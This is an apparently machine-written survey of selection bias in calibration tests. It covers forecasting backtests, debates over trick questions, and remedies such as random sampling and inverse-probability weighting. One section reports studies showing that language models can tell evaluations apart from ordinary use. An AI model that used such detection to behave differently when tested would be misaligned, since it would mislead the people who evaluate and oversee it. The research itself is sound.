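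Twins work better for testing discrimination. A forecaster who usually gives the real event a higher chance than its twin has some skill, provided nothing in the wording shows which one a model invented. But Paleka and colleagues found that many questions were still too specific after researchers had added twins. A twin of the Detroit question would presumably name another street, which would be just as strange to ask about in advance.

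### Questions without a Yes or No

More recent projects have changed how models write the questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) still start from news reports but ask for a name or place, such as who Ukraine's next prime minister will be. A forecaster therefore can't gain from a habit of answering Yes or from recognising invented options.

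A model wrote about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles. A second model checked these and chose at most one per article. Over 40% of the chosen questions still contained the answer, although the instructions had warned against this. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact words of the answer removed the rest. After further filtering by answer type and date, about 52,000 questions remained.

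Chandak and colleagues tested whether the cleaning mattered by training the same small model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. With the leaked answers removed, training made it better, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. Training on the full set also improved the model's calibration on SimpleQA and two academic benchmarks. None of these comes from news reports, so the model must have learned more than the habits of news-based questions.

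But these questions still depend on what happened, because each one assumes there was something to report. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 40% chance that a country will appoint no prime minister by July, and a 30% chance that it will appoint the favourite. If researchers write the question only when an appointment takes place, the favourite will get the job in half of those cases, and the 30% forecast will look too low. Goel and colleagues report this penalty in their test of agents on events from early 2026, where DeepSeek V4 Pro often put probability on outcomes such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. In a live test, where nobody knew whether there would be an appointment, some of those forecasts might have been right.

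Chandak and colleagues accept that relying on news biases their questions, and that the press reports some events late, which makes those events easier to "predict". They argue that late reporting shouldn't affect comparisons between models. Paleka and colleagues are more cautious about flaws in backtests generally, because some systems may exploit them more than others, which would change the rankings.

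Goel and colleagues tried to deal with late reporting by moving each question's date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. One question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States in April 2026 after measles outbreaks. The agency named Mexico in January, but a model with web search judged that the answer had been clear since November 2025, so the researchers discarded the question. They kept only 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles.

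Some of their other filters could affect calibration. They removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025 as too easy. If those confident answers were correct, removing them is a mild form of adversarial filtering, and similar models will look more overconfident on the remaining questions. They also removed questions that models couldn't answer even with full web access in April 2026, which probably got rid of some wrong answer keys.

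The best agent, GPT 5.5, got about 25% of the questions right. It gave a probability of at least 50% to 27% of its wrong answers, and at least 75% to 9% of them. Goel and colleagues describe this as significant overconfidence, but these percentages don't establish that because they leave out the right answers. Across 330 questions, the agent gave about 68 wrong answers at 50% or more, and about 82 right answers at any probability. If all 82 right answers were also at 50% or more, then 55% of the answers in that range were right, which would be good calibration if their average probability was 55%. If only half of the right answers were in that range, then 38% of the answers there were right, which would be clear overconfidence.

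### Hiding the outcome from the question writer

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept the convenience of backtesting but restricted what the question writer could see. Their program collects news up to a chosen past date and writes Yes/No questions from that material alone. A separate model then looks up the answers in later sources. This prevents the question writer from using the articles to pick events because they happened, unless the articles already report them. However, if the writer is a language model trained on more recent text, some outcomes in its training data might still influence the questions.

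They used 5,120 such questions to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on later questions. Calibration error fell from 17% to 6% on 500 questions written by their own program, and from 22% to 10% on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. If the model had mainly learned patterns specific to the program that wrote its training questions, it should have improved less on the Metaculus questions, but it improved about as much on both sets.

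Outcomes can still affect which of these questions are kept, because Turtel and colleagues discard any that the second model can't resolve with high confidence. Confirming that something happened is often easier than confirming that it didn't. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance, and the model confirms all 30 that happen but can't resolve 14 of the 70 that don't. Of the 86 questions left, 35% resolve Yes, so a calibrated forecaster who said 30% looks 5 points too low. Turtel and colleagues don't report whether the discarded questions were disproportionately Yes or No.

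Researchers can avoid knowing the outcomes by having a program write questions before the events and then waiting. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this with fixed templates and data from 72 websites, producing questions such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will fall within a two-degree range. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, wanted more varied questions, so they had AI agents research each topic on the web. In the autumn of 2025, the agents used news articles and company forecasts to draft 14,073 questions about the rest of the year. Strict checks for quality, clarity and duplicates left 1,499, which the researchers resolved in January 2026.

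These questions resolved Yes 29% of the time, close to Metaculus's rate of roughly 30%. An expert who checked 100 of them found that three should have been voided and that the automatic system had resolved four wrongly. The hardest to resolve were questions that required searching a database, such as a US sanctions list, and questions about obscure events, where finding no report doesn't prove that the event didn't happen.

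The five model combinations that Bosse and colleagues tested all overestimated how often the answer would be Yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. One likely reason is that many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and these almost always resolved No. The best forecaster, Gemini 3 Pro, had a root-mean-square calibration error of about 11 points, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 16.

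A backtest based on news reports could easily have hidden this fault. If events that happened had been only 1.6 times as likely to become questions as events that didn't, about 40% of the answers would have been Yes instead of 29%, and the models' average forecasts would have looked about right.

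## Should a well-calibrated answerer allow for trick questions?

People disagree about whether an answerer who suspects that a quiz writer has picked surprising questions should lower its confidence. On one view, being well calibrated includes noticing what kind of test one is taking, so staying 80% confident throughout a quiz full of trick questions is a mistake. On the other view, confidence about whether New York or Rome is farther north should depend on what one knows about cities, and if the score then looks bad, that is because of the tester's choice of cities.

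### When a poor score is evidence of irrationality

Dorst distinguishes three quantities for the answers that someone gave with 80% confidence: the stated 80%, the share of those answers that were right, and the average confidence that the person's evidence justified. Someone is irrationally overconfident if they state more confidence than their evidence justifies. But a tester can't observe justified confidence, and has to use the share of right answers as a guide to it.

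A low score does not always mean that someone reasoned badly. One of Dorst's characters, Georgie, gets most of her geography wrong because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Her low score shows that she is misinformed, but she may have reasoned perfectly well from what she read.

To show when the guide works, Dorst imagines a collection of old coins, each with its own bias towards heads or tails. Each stone tablet records a coin's markings on one side and the result of tossing it on the other. Bianca claims that she can work out a coin's bias from its markings. We can test her by showing her the markings on a random sample of tablets. If about 80% of her 80% predictions come true, that supports her claim, and if only 60% do, that counts against it. We can draw these conclusions without reading the markings ourselves, because we know that coins with an 80% bias towards heads should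 land heads about 80% of the time.

Under Dorst's Deference condition, a tester should adopt whatever confidence the person's evidence justified, just as someone who knows a coin's bias should use it as their confidence that the coin will land heads. Deference is reasonable when the person knows everything the tester knows about how the test was made, and also knows the questions. The tester should then expect a rational person to be calibrated, so a bad score is evidence of irrationality.

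The expectation fails when the tester has relevant information that the answerer lacks. Suppose an archivist has secretly thrown away half of the tablets on which the likelier side came up. Even if Bianca read every coin perfectly, only 67% of her 80% predictions would come true. But if someone had told her about the archivist, she should have said 67%. Dorst's argument therefore doesn't excuse an answerer who knows about the tricks, because justified confidence depends on all of the answerer's evidence, including evidence about the test.

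### Comparing people with a simulated rational answerer

Even in a fair test, the tester eventually learns how many answers were right, which the answerer didn't know. Dorst argues that on a two-option test, the tester can infer little from this number about whether someone's confidence was rational. A person who is 90% sure that Phoenix is larger than Denver, when the evidence justifies only 70%, picks Phoenix, just as a rational person would. But an unusually low number of right answers does suggest that the person had bad luck or misleading evidence, and nobody can allow for bad luck in advance.

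Dorst simulated this with coins whose biases were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and had Bianca judge each coin's bias perfectly. In the trials where she happened to get 75% right, her mean confidence was also 75%. When she got only 60% right, her mean confidence was 72.7%, so she looked overconfident by almost 13 points, and she looked underconfident by 13 points when she got 90% right.

Dorst therefore proposes that testers first model how the questions were chosen, then simulate how a rational answerer would score on such a test, and compare real people with that simulated answerer instead of with the diagonal line of perfect calibration. Dorst tried this on 200 Americans, who compared random pairs from the 20 largest US cities.

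| Questions | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 points |
| Hard (under 75% of answers right) | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 points |
| Easy (over 75% of answers right) | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 points |

The 75% confidence and 45% accuracy that Dorst quotes at the start of the paper come from the hard questions. Because Dorst used the results to sort the questions, the sorting created part of that gap.

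The simulated rational answerer also looked overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but real people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding large random errors to the simulated confidence brought it close to the real results, but the simulation hardly ever produced a set of questions as hard as the real one. Only 183 of 8 million trials had 51.5% or fewer right. Dorst then let the evidence about cities be more misleading in some trials than in others, so that errors clustered. This version fitted the data well with smaller random errors, but Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the results and advises readers to treat it cautiously. A model that allows evidence to be as misleading as necessary could make almost any score look rational, so a tester would need an independent reason for how misleading the model lets the evidence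 be.

Philosophers also disagree about Deference. If two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, a tester who learns that someone's evidence justified 80% confidence needn't be 80% confident too. Dorst leaves open whether a poor calibration score could still show irrationality in that case.

### Kahneman and Tversky's case for calibration

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended a stricter standard in the 1990s, in reply to Gigerenzer's *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). Gigerenzer argued that a gap between confidence in single answers and the share of right answers doesn't violate probability theory. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so for them a single answer has no probability, and confidence in it can't be compared with the share of right answers. Subjectivists do assign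 probabilities to single events, but require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated". Most experimenters had explicitly told people to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. Anyone whose confidence was too high had therefore either expected to do better than they did or failed to use the scale as instructed. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that people use probabilities to communicate. Suppose a surgeon says she is 99% confident that a patient will recover completely, and the patient learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she says this. The patient may be justifiably upset, even after hearing the frequentist view of probability.

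The surgeon example makes a strong case for calibration on the patients a surgeon actually treats. It doesn't follow that she should be calibrated on any set of cases someone else puts together. If a lawyer collected mainly the operations that went wrong, a 75% success rate in that collection would be weak evidence about her judgement.

Kahneman and Tversky accept that deliberately choosing surprising questions can produce spurious overconfidence. They deny that this explains most of the overconfidence psychologists have found, since people are also overconfident about recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody could have selected the questions in a biased way. They also doubt that anyone can say what would count as a representative set of questions about politics or baseball.

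### Judging one answer and judging a whole test

People seem to allow for trick questions when they estimate their total score, but not when they state their confidence in a single answer. The table shows this for the students in the second Konstanz experiment who estimated their score after every 50 questions, and for R. S. May's earlier study of psychology knowledge, which Kahneman and Tversky describe.

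| Questions | Mean confidence in single answers | Estimated share right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, quiz questions | 71.0% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Konstanz, random city pairs | 79.2% | 63.5% | 74.5% |
| May, psychology | 81% | 63% | 72% |

Someone who is 71% confident on average should expect 35 or 36 right answers out of 50, but the Konstanz students expected 26. If confidence is a probability, these judgements contradict each other. The students could have resolved the contradiction by lowering their confidence on every question, even though they couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong.

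Gigerenzer and colleagues say the gap arises because people draw on different experience for the two judgements. They answer a question about Heidelberg and Bonn using what they know about German cities, but estimate their score using what they know about quizzes. Interviews after the experiment support this. Most students explained their confidence with facts about cities, such as a place's location in the industrial Ruhr, where most cities are large, and none appeared to have used their expected score. Of the 97 students, 67 estimated that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong, although the researchers had told them that the two figures should match.

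Kahneman and Tversky draw much the same distinction between an inside view, based on the details of the case, and an outside view, based on how similar cases usually turn out. They think people rely too much on the inside view. For example, students and professors keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even though they know they tend to do this.

When students estimated their score after every two questions instead of every 50, the gap fell from 19 points to 7 on the quiz questions and from 16 to 3 on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that after only two questions, students could still remember how confident they had been and used that to estimate their score.

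The outside view would have helped the students on the quiz questions but hurt them on the random city pairs. If they had lowered their average confidence to match their estimated scores, they would have gone from overconfident by 14 points to underconfident by 5 on the quiz questions, and from overconfident by 5 points to underconfident by 11 on the city pairs.

The experiments don't show what people would do if they knew how the questions had been chosen. Even the warning about overconfidence in the first Konstanz experiment didn't mention misleading questions.

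### What it costs to allow for tricks

Suppose an AI model is calibrated on ordinary questions and takes a test with a selection ratio of 2. Of the answers it would normally give 80% confidence, 67% will be right. It can correct its calibration on the test by giving those answers 67% confidence instead, but if it does the same on ordinary questions, it will be underconfident by 13 points.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence score, selected test | Overconfidence score, ordinary questions | Brier score, selected test | Brier score, ordinary questions |
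|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +13 points | 0 points | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| 67% | 0 points | −13 points | 0.222 | 0.178 |

Using the wrong figure adds 0.018 to the Brier score in either case. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore weight the two figures by how often it expects each kind. The best figure is 79% if one question in ten comes from a test like this, and 73% if half do. A model that mostly answers users' own questions should make only a small allowance for trick questions.

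The practical consequences depend on how people use the answers. A doctor who double-checks any answer below 75% confidence would check every answer given at 67%, although four in five of them are right on ordinary questions. On the selected test, if a doctor trusted the 80% figure, a third of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

Allowing for tricks can also change the answer itself. Suppose someone is 60% confident that New York is farther north than Rome. In a quiz with a selection ratio of 2, they would be right on only 43% of such questions, so with two options they should switch to Rome and say 57%. Switching on all such questions would raise their accuracy on the quiz to 57%, but lower it from 60% to 40% on ordinary questions. Their quiz score would then depend partly on how well they understood quiz writers.

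The answerer also has to guess how strong the selection is. If the ratio were 4 instead of 2, only half of the answers it had lowered from 80% to 67% confidence would be right, and it would still be overconfident by 17 points.

### Can AI models make the adjustment?

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports perhaps the closest experiment to warning a model about trick questions. It tests models on questions with false premises, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" (she won two). Some methods only ask the model the question, while others first tell it to look for false premises. The methods that did better on the trick questions tended to do worse on ordinary ones, because the models also rejected true premises. In one test on cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false premises, but also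 78 of 116 true ones.

To find out which problem matters more in practice, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions that users had put to chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. When they weighted the results by that share, simply asking the question worked best. They measured how models handled premises, not how confident the models were, but confidence involves a similar trade-off, since a warning that helps on a test full of trick questions can do harm where such questions are rare.

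A prompt can change the confidence a model states. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that models stayed highly confident whatever the input, and changed their behaviour significantly only when explicitly prompted to. Lowering confidence on every question would therefore be easy, but a useful adjustment would have to apply only to tests with selected questions.

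Models have some ability to recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models judged whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use, and separated the two with an AUC above 0.75. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models, with an AUC above 0.7. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cautions that apparent awareness may be a reaction to surface features of benchmarks, such as prompt format.

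A model that recognised a test would still need to know how the testers had chosen the questions to adjust its confidence correctly. A multiple-choice exam can look the same whether or not someone has removed the questions that models get right. Michael and colleagues found that models' tendency towards overconfidence varied between question sets. A model that lowered its confidence whenever it noticed an exam could therefore become underconfident on sets where it had been well calibrated.

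Developers can also use questions with known answers to train a model's confidence or correct it afterwards, but the result depends partly on which questions they use. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of questions and tested them on another. Calibration error still fell by about 14 points on average, so much of the benefit carried over. Corrections transferred well from TriviaQA to the science questions in SciQ, but less well to or from PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on three sets of mathematics questions and found that transfer between two sets often worked better in one direction than in the other.

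*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. It tests a system that answers only when a score based on the model's probabilities passes a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold using hard questions, the system declined to answer almost all the easy ones. When they set it using easy questions, it answered all of the easy ones, with an average error risk of 0.8%. The contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the same kind of score to sort questions into easy and hard. Still, a developer who tuned a model's confidence on a benchmark of questions it had gotten wrong could also make it decline easy questions.

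These experiments compare question sets that differ in subject or difficulty, which a model may be able to notice. They don't compare selected and unselected questions from the same source, which would give a model far fewer clues. *CALIBER* (2026) comes closer by including SimpleQA, the set that OpenAI filtered using its own models' errors. Training confidence on mathematics problems improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, however, the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, which left few correct answers for judging their confidence.

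## How can a calibration test be built or corrected to avoid the bias?

Testers can do more about this bias than answerers, because they decide which questions go into the test. The most reliable remedy is to draw the questions at random from a defined population. Correcting an existing test is harder, because it requires a record of the questions removed during selection.

### Drawing questions at random

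In the 1940s, Brunswik studied how well people judge size by interrupting a student at random moments in her day, on the street, on campus and at home. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how she estimated whichever length stood out most to her at that moment. Nobody had chosen the objects for being deceptive. Brunswik called this approach representative design. He preferred to sample situations at random from a defined population, though testing the whole population would be better still where feasible.

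Hertwig and Ortmann give an example in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy* of how asking every question in a set avoids the bias. Someone who knows only that Canberra is Australia's capital, and always picks it as the larger city, is right in 14 of the 19 pairings between Canberra and the other cities in Australia's 20 largest. If they were 74% confident in each answer, they would look well calibrated on all 19 pairings, but badly overconfident if the test used only the five with bigger cities, such as Sydney.

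Random sampling removes the effect of an author's preference for surprising answers and of a filter that selects for a model's failures, because neither can affect which questions are drawn. It doesn't correct a wrong answer key. It also has more evidence behind it than any other remedy, including the German city experiments, the later review of 130 samples, and the census questions for language models. The main drawback is that many of the questions will be easy, so a tester needs a large sample to see enough errors.

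Running that many questions can be expensive. Testing one model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, can cost up to $9,337, according to a figure cited by Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They recommend a probability sample, in which every question has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Some researchers instead use earlier models' results to pick a small, informative subset. But according to a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, cited in the same paper, none of these methods consistently beats a random subset when the new model is more accurate than the earlier ones.

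Kawano and colleagues also show that a bigger sample can't make up for a biased one. They took conversations in which users had rated every chatbot reply, and drew samples in which replies the users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. The error in estimated satisfaction stayed about the same as the samples grew. The 95% intervals contained the true figure far less than 95% of the time, and less often with larger samples.

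Someone still has to choose the population to sample from. Insurers have the same problem when they estimate a customer's chance of dying within ten years, because age, occupation, income and diet each place the customer in a different group with a different death rate. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they don't know how to identify the right population, but they suggest practical approaches, such as using a small, complete one like all African states, or studying how often people come across different cities in newspapers. Brunswik took his questions from daily life.

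A calibration test for a chatbot could avoid the bias by taking a random sample of what users ask and paying experts to find the answers. The sample has to come from all conversations because, as Kawano and colleagues point out, those that reach human graders have often attracted a complaint or an automatic flag.

A tester can also draw questions from a broad population and report results for narrower groups separately. In nearly a fifth of random pairs of American cities with over 200,000 people, both cities have over 400,000. A single large test could therefore have shown that Austrian students were calibrated on pairs from the full set of cities and overconfident on pairs of the larger ones. Readers could then choose the result closest to their own use, provided the tester had fixed the groups before seeing the scores.

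### Making a test hard without using the answers

A tester who wants harder questions can select them by the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model answers 10,000 questions that have no answer key yet. The tester sorts them into five levels of confidence, draws 200 at random from each level, and only then asks experts for the right answers. The tester can't favour the model's mistakes, because nobody knows yet which answers are wrong. Having experts answer 1,000 questions instead of 10,000 also saves money. To get an overall score, the tester weights each level's result by that level's share of the original 10,000 questions.

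The evidence for this method is indirect. When Juslin and colleagues ordered their representative samples of questions by people's mean confidence, overconfidence stayed near zero whether confidence was high or low. Overconfidence was higher in the selected samples, but also fairly constant. So people didn't look more overconfident on sets of questions that made them feel unsure. However, the comparison used whole sets, and nobody had built them by selecting uncertain questions.

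Selecting questions by a model's confidence is safe only for testing that same model. Suppose a second model gives 80% confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on questions where the first model had low confidence. On a test made of those questions, the second model would look overconfident by 15 percentage points. To test several models, the tester needs to select questions separately for each one, using that model's confidence, or give them all the same random sample.

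Choosing a difficult topic is simpler, and it doesn't favour errors within the topic if the tester then samples questions from it at random. The result applies only to that topic. If the tester chooses the topic after seeing where the model did badly, the answers are again influencing which questions are selected.

Test-makers can also flag questions instead of deleting them. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, keeps 1,601 questions that an automated audit flagged, nearly half of its total. According to the paper, deleting them would have biased the remaining questions towards whatever the panel of models happened not to know. The flags let users calculate results with and without those questions.

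### Measuring difficulty and overconfidence separately

Researchers often want to know whether a model is more overconfident on hard topics. If they measure difficulty and overconfidence with the same questions, bad luck on a topic makes the topic look harder and the model look more overconfident. They can avoid this by splitting each topic's questions, as Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) did in *Overconfidence*. With 40 questions per topic, they would use 20 to decide which topics are hard and the other 20 to measure overconfidence. The smaller samples make the estimates less precise. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the standard error for each topic rises from about 7 percentage points to about 10.

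Splitting works for topics but not for single questions, which can't be divided. A tester might try using one set of a model's answers to select hard questions and a fresh set to score the model. Li (2026) tested something similar in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, using stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark that presents each task in two prompt formats. Li simulated panels of filter models and kept a task only if fewer than half of the panel solved it.

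With eight models on the panel, a member scored about 4 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. When Li scored the members on their answers in the other prompt format, which was not used in the filtering, they still lost 1.2 points. Fresh answers therefore remove only some of the bias, because a model that misunderstands a task in one format tends to misunderstand it in the other. Li measured accuracy, so the effect on calibration depends on whether confidence falls too.

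Larger panels reduced the penalty, to 0.4 points with 96 members. A more direct solution is to use some models to identify the hard questions and test only the other models. This doesn't remove the effect of errors that related models share. Compared with a more varied panel, an eight-model panel with half its members from one family lowered the scores of other models in that family by about 0.7 points relative to comparable outsiders. It therefore makes sense to keep each family entirely on the panel or entirely among the tested models.

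### Estimating difficulty from many models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use its simplest version:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method improves on a raw failure rate because it accounts for which models failed. If models miss two questions equally often, the one that only weak models miss is easier than the one that strong models miss.

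Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of them, the difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range to match the even spread. That spread is a default for testers who don't know what mix of difficulties they want. Someone who knows how hard users' questions usually are could weight a benchmark's questions to match.

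This kind of weighting corrects for a test that is too hard or too easy overall, but it can't undo outcome-based selection. Suppose a filter model would normally get 73% of the questions at some difficulty level right, but the filter kept only the ones the model got wrong. The model's accuracy at that level is then zero, however much weight the level is given.

Estimates of question difficulty can also be imprecise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of distinct models can be much less precise than those from the large samples of people who take ordinary exams. It proposes using the probability that a model gives the correct option, which carries more information than a right-or-wrong score. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts at each question, and found that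 leaving out any one model changed little. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full version of NIST's report on benchmark accuracy, recommends related statistical models that also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions.

### Backtests

If a test includes only old forecasting questions that the researcher could already have graded whichever way they turned out, it loses many questions with distant deadlines. The researcher could keep some of them by changing "before 2036" to an earlier date, as long as they use the same date for every such question and choose it without looking at the outcomes.

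The rule works best with questions written before the events, because it doesn't correct the bias of questions written from later news, and opposite-outcome twins correct that bias only partly. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date. One election result can then distort only one period, though each extra period needs its own questions.

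### Weighting the questions that survived

A tester can sometimes reverse a filter's effect after the questions have been filtered. Suppose the model used for filtering gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The filter keeps all 200 questions the model got wrong and a random 200 of those it got right, so the model's accuracy on the finished test is 50% and its overconfidence score is 30 points.

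Each hit had a one-in-four chance of staying, so each remaining hit stands for four in the original pool. Counting every hit four times and every miss once gives 800 right out of 1,000. Accuracy returns to 80% and the overconfidence score to zero. This is inverse-probability weighting:

corrected accuracy = Σ (weight × result) ÷ Σ weight, where weight = 1 ÷ chance of being kept

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A tester can apply the same weights at each confidence level to correct the whole calibration curve.

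Whoever ran the filter could have counted the 800 correct answers directly, so the method is more useful for other models that take the finished test. Suppose a second model also gives 80% confidence on every question and is right on 80% of the pool. The table shows that it shares some of the filter model's errors.

| Filter model's answer | Questions in pool | Questions kept | Second model right, kept questions | Weight | Weighted right answers |
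|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 200 | 170 | 4 | 680 |
| Wrong | 200 | 200 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 290 | – | 800 |

The weights raise the second model's measured accuracy from 72.5% to the correct 80%. They depend on whether the filter model got each question right. If the tester instead gave a weight of 4 to the questions the second model got right, its measured accuracy would be 91%, and it would look underconfident by 11 points. Other testers can therefore apply the correction only if the test-makers publish the filter model's result, or the weight, for every question.

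The correction fails if the filter discarded every hit. The 200 remaining questions all have a weight of 1, and no reweighting can make them represent the missing 800. The second model is right on 120 of the 200, but it could have got none or all of the other 800 right, so its accuracy on the full pool could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. Li makes the same point about any rule that gives some items no chance of being included.

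Keeping a small random sample of the rejected questions solves this. If the test-makers save 100 of the 800, each saved question counts eight times. If the second model gets 85 of them right, the estimate is again 80%. The standard error from sampling only 100 is about 3 percentage points. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system that uses this method. Its program passes some content without human review, people audit a sample of what it passed, and the developers weight each audited item by the inverse of its recorded chance of being audited.

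Very large weights make the result unstable, a common criticism of such methods that *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) repeats. If a filter keeps each of the 800 hits with a 1% chance, about eight will remain, each with a weight of 100. Chance could easily leave five or eleven instead, and the corrected accuracy would then be 71% or 85% rather than 80%. The PinSieve developers limit extreme weights for this reason, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias.

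### When nobody recorded the chance of being kept

Most existing benchmarks don't include these probabilities, so a tester might try to estimate them from visible features such as topic or length. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of weighting to work. Among items with the same visible features, the share with each correct label must be the same in the test as in the target population, and the test must include every kind of item found in that population. Filtering questions by a model's errors breaks the equivalent of the first condition, because among questions that look alike, the filter disproportionately keeps the ones the model got wrong.

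*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows that such weights may achieve little. The paper's measure of how faithfully a model's answers follow its written reasoning was 51% across all problems but about 58% on those the model solved correctly. Weighting the solved problems by their number of steps removed only 23% of the difference, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

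*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) includes a medical simulation in which whether a patient got tested depended on one factor available to the prediction model and another that wasn't. Weights based on the available factor made no difference, while weights based on the true chance of testing substantially improved the predictions. Real testers rarely know that chance unless someone recorded it. Kawano and colleagues warn that the graded sample alone can't show whether an assumed correction is right.

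### What test-makers should publish

Li audited ten widely used datasets for tasks such as search and recommendation. Seven left out between 20% and almost all of the items that could have been evaluated, and five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. For benchmarks filtered with models, Li recommends publishing the names and families of the filter models, the exact filtering rule, including how it handles ties, and every model's result on every item. A calibration test should also report the number of rejected questions and the filter models' confidence on them. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and invited comments on a draft guide.

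Testers should report discrimination as well as calibration, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. For forecasters, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. But discrimination also depends on the questions. Across 16 experiments, Koriat found that people were more confident in their right answers on questions most people got right, but more confident in their wrong answers on questions most people got wrong. A test with many misleading questions can therefore make people seem unable to tell what they know.

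### When rankings can be trusted

Comparing models on the same questions avoids some of these problems. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that if choosing a subset of questions shifts and stretches every model's score in the same way, the models' ranking stays the same. A tester could then say that one model is less overconfident than another on those questions, without claiming that either is overconfident in general.

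The selection can affect some models more than others. In the weighting example, both models are perfectly calibrated on the full pool, but on the filtered test the filter model looks overconfident by 30 points and the other by 7.5. A ranking based on the filtered test would show a large difference between two equally calibrated models.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a mismatch in question difficulty can change a comparison between two models. For example, if one model's lead changes by at most 5 points for each tenth of the difficulty range, and the questions are on average a tenth of the range away from the intended mix, the measured lead will be within 5 points of the true one. The proof assumes that a model's expected score depends only on difficulty. This assumption fails for the model used to filter the questions, which does worse on the remaining questions than other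 models of the same ability.

Li found that model rankings on MMLU-Pro were stable among stronger models but not when weaker ones were included. The benchmark's makers had removed exam questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared the rankings of 75 models, including five of those eight, on all the original questions and on those that survived. The order reversed in 261 of 2,775 pairs of models, while random subsets of the same size would have reversed 16 to 39. Most of the extra reversals involved models that were close to guessing on the surviving questions. Among the 35 models that got at least 30% of those questions right, only 7 of 595 pairs reversed, which is within the range for random subsets.

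The clearest reversals appeared when Li added models descended from the filter models. Thirty-six reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all of them, the model that fell behind was a descendant of two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and the Llama 2 family had four of the eight votes in the filter. The makers' later review may also have contributed to the reversals, since the published data don't show which step removed each question.
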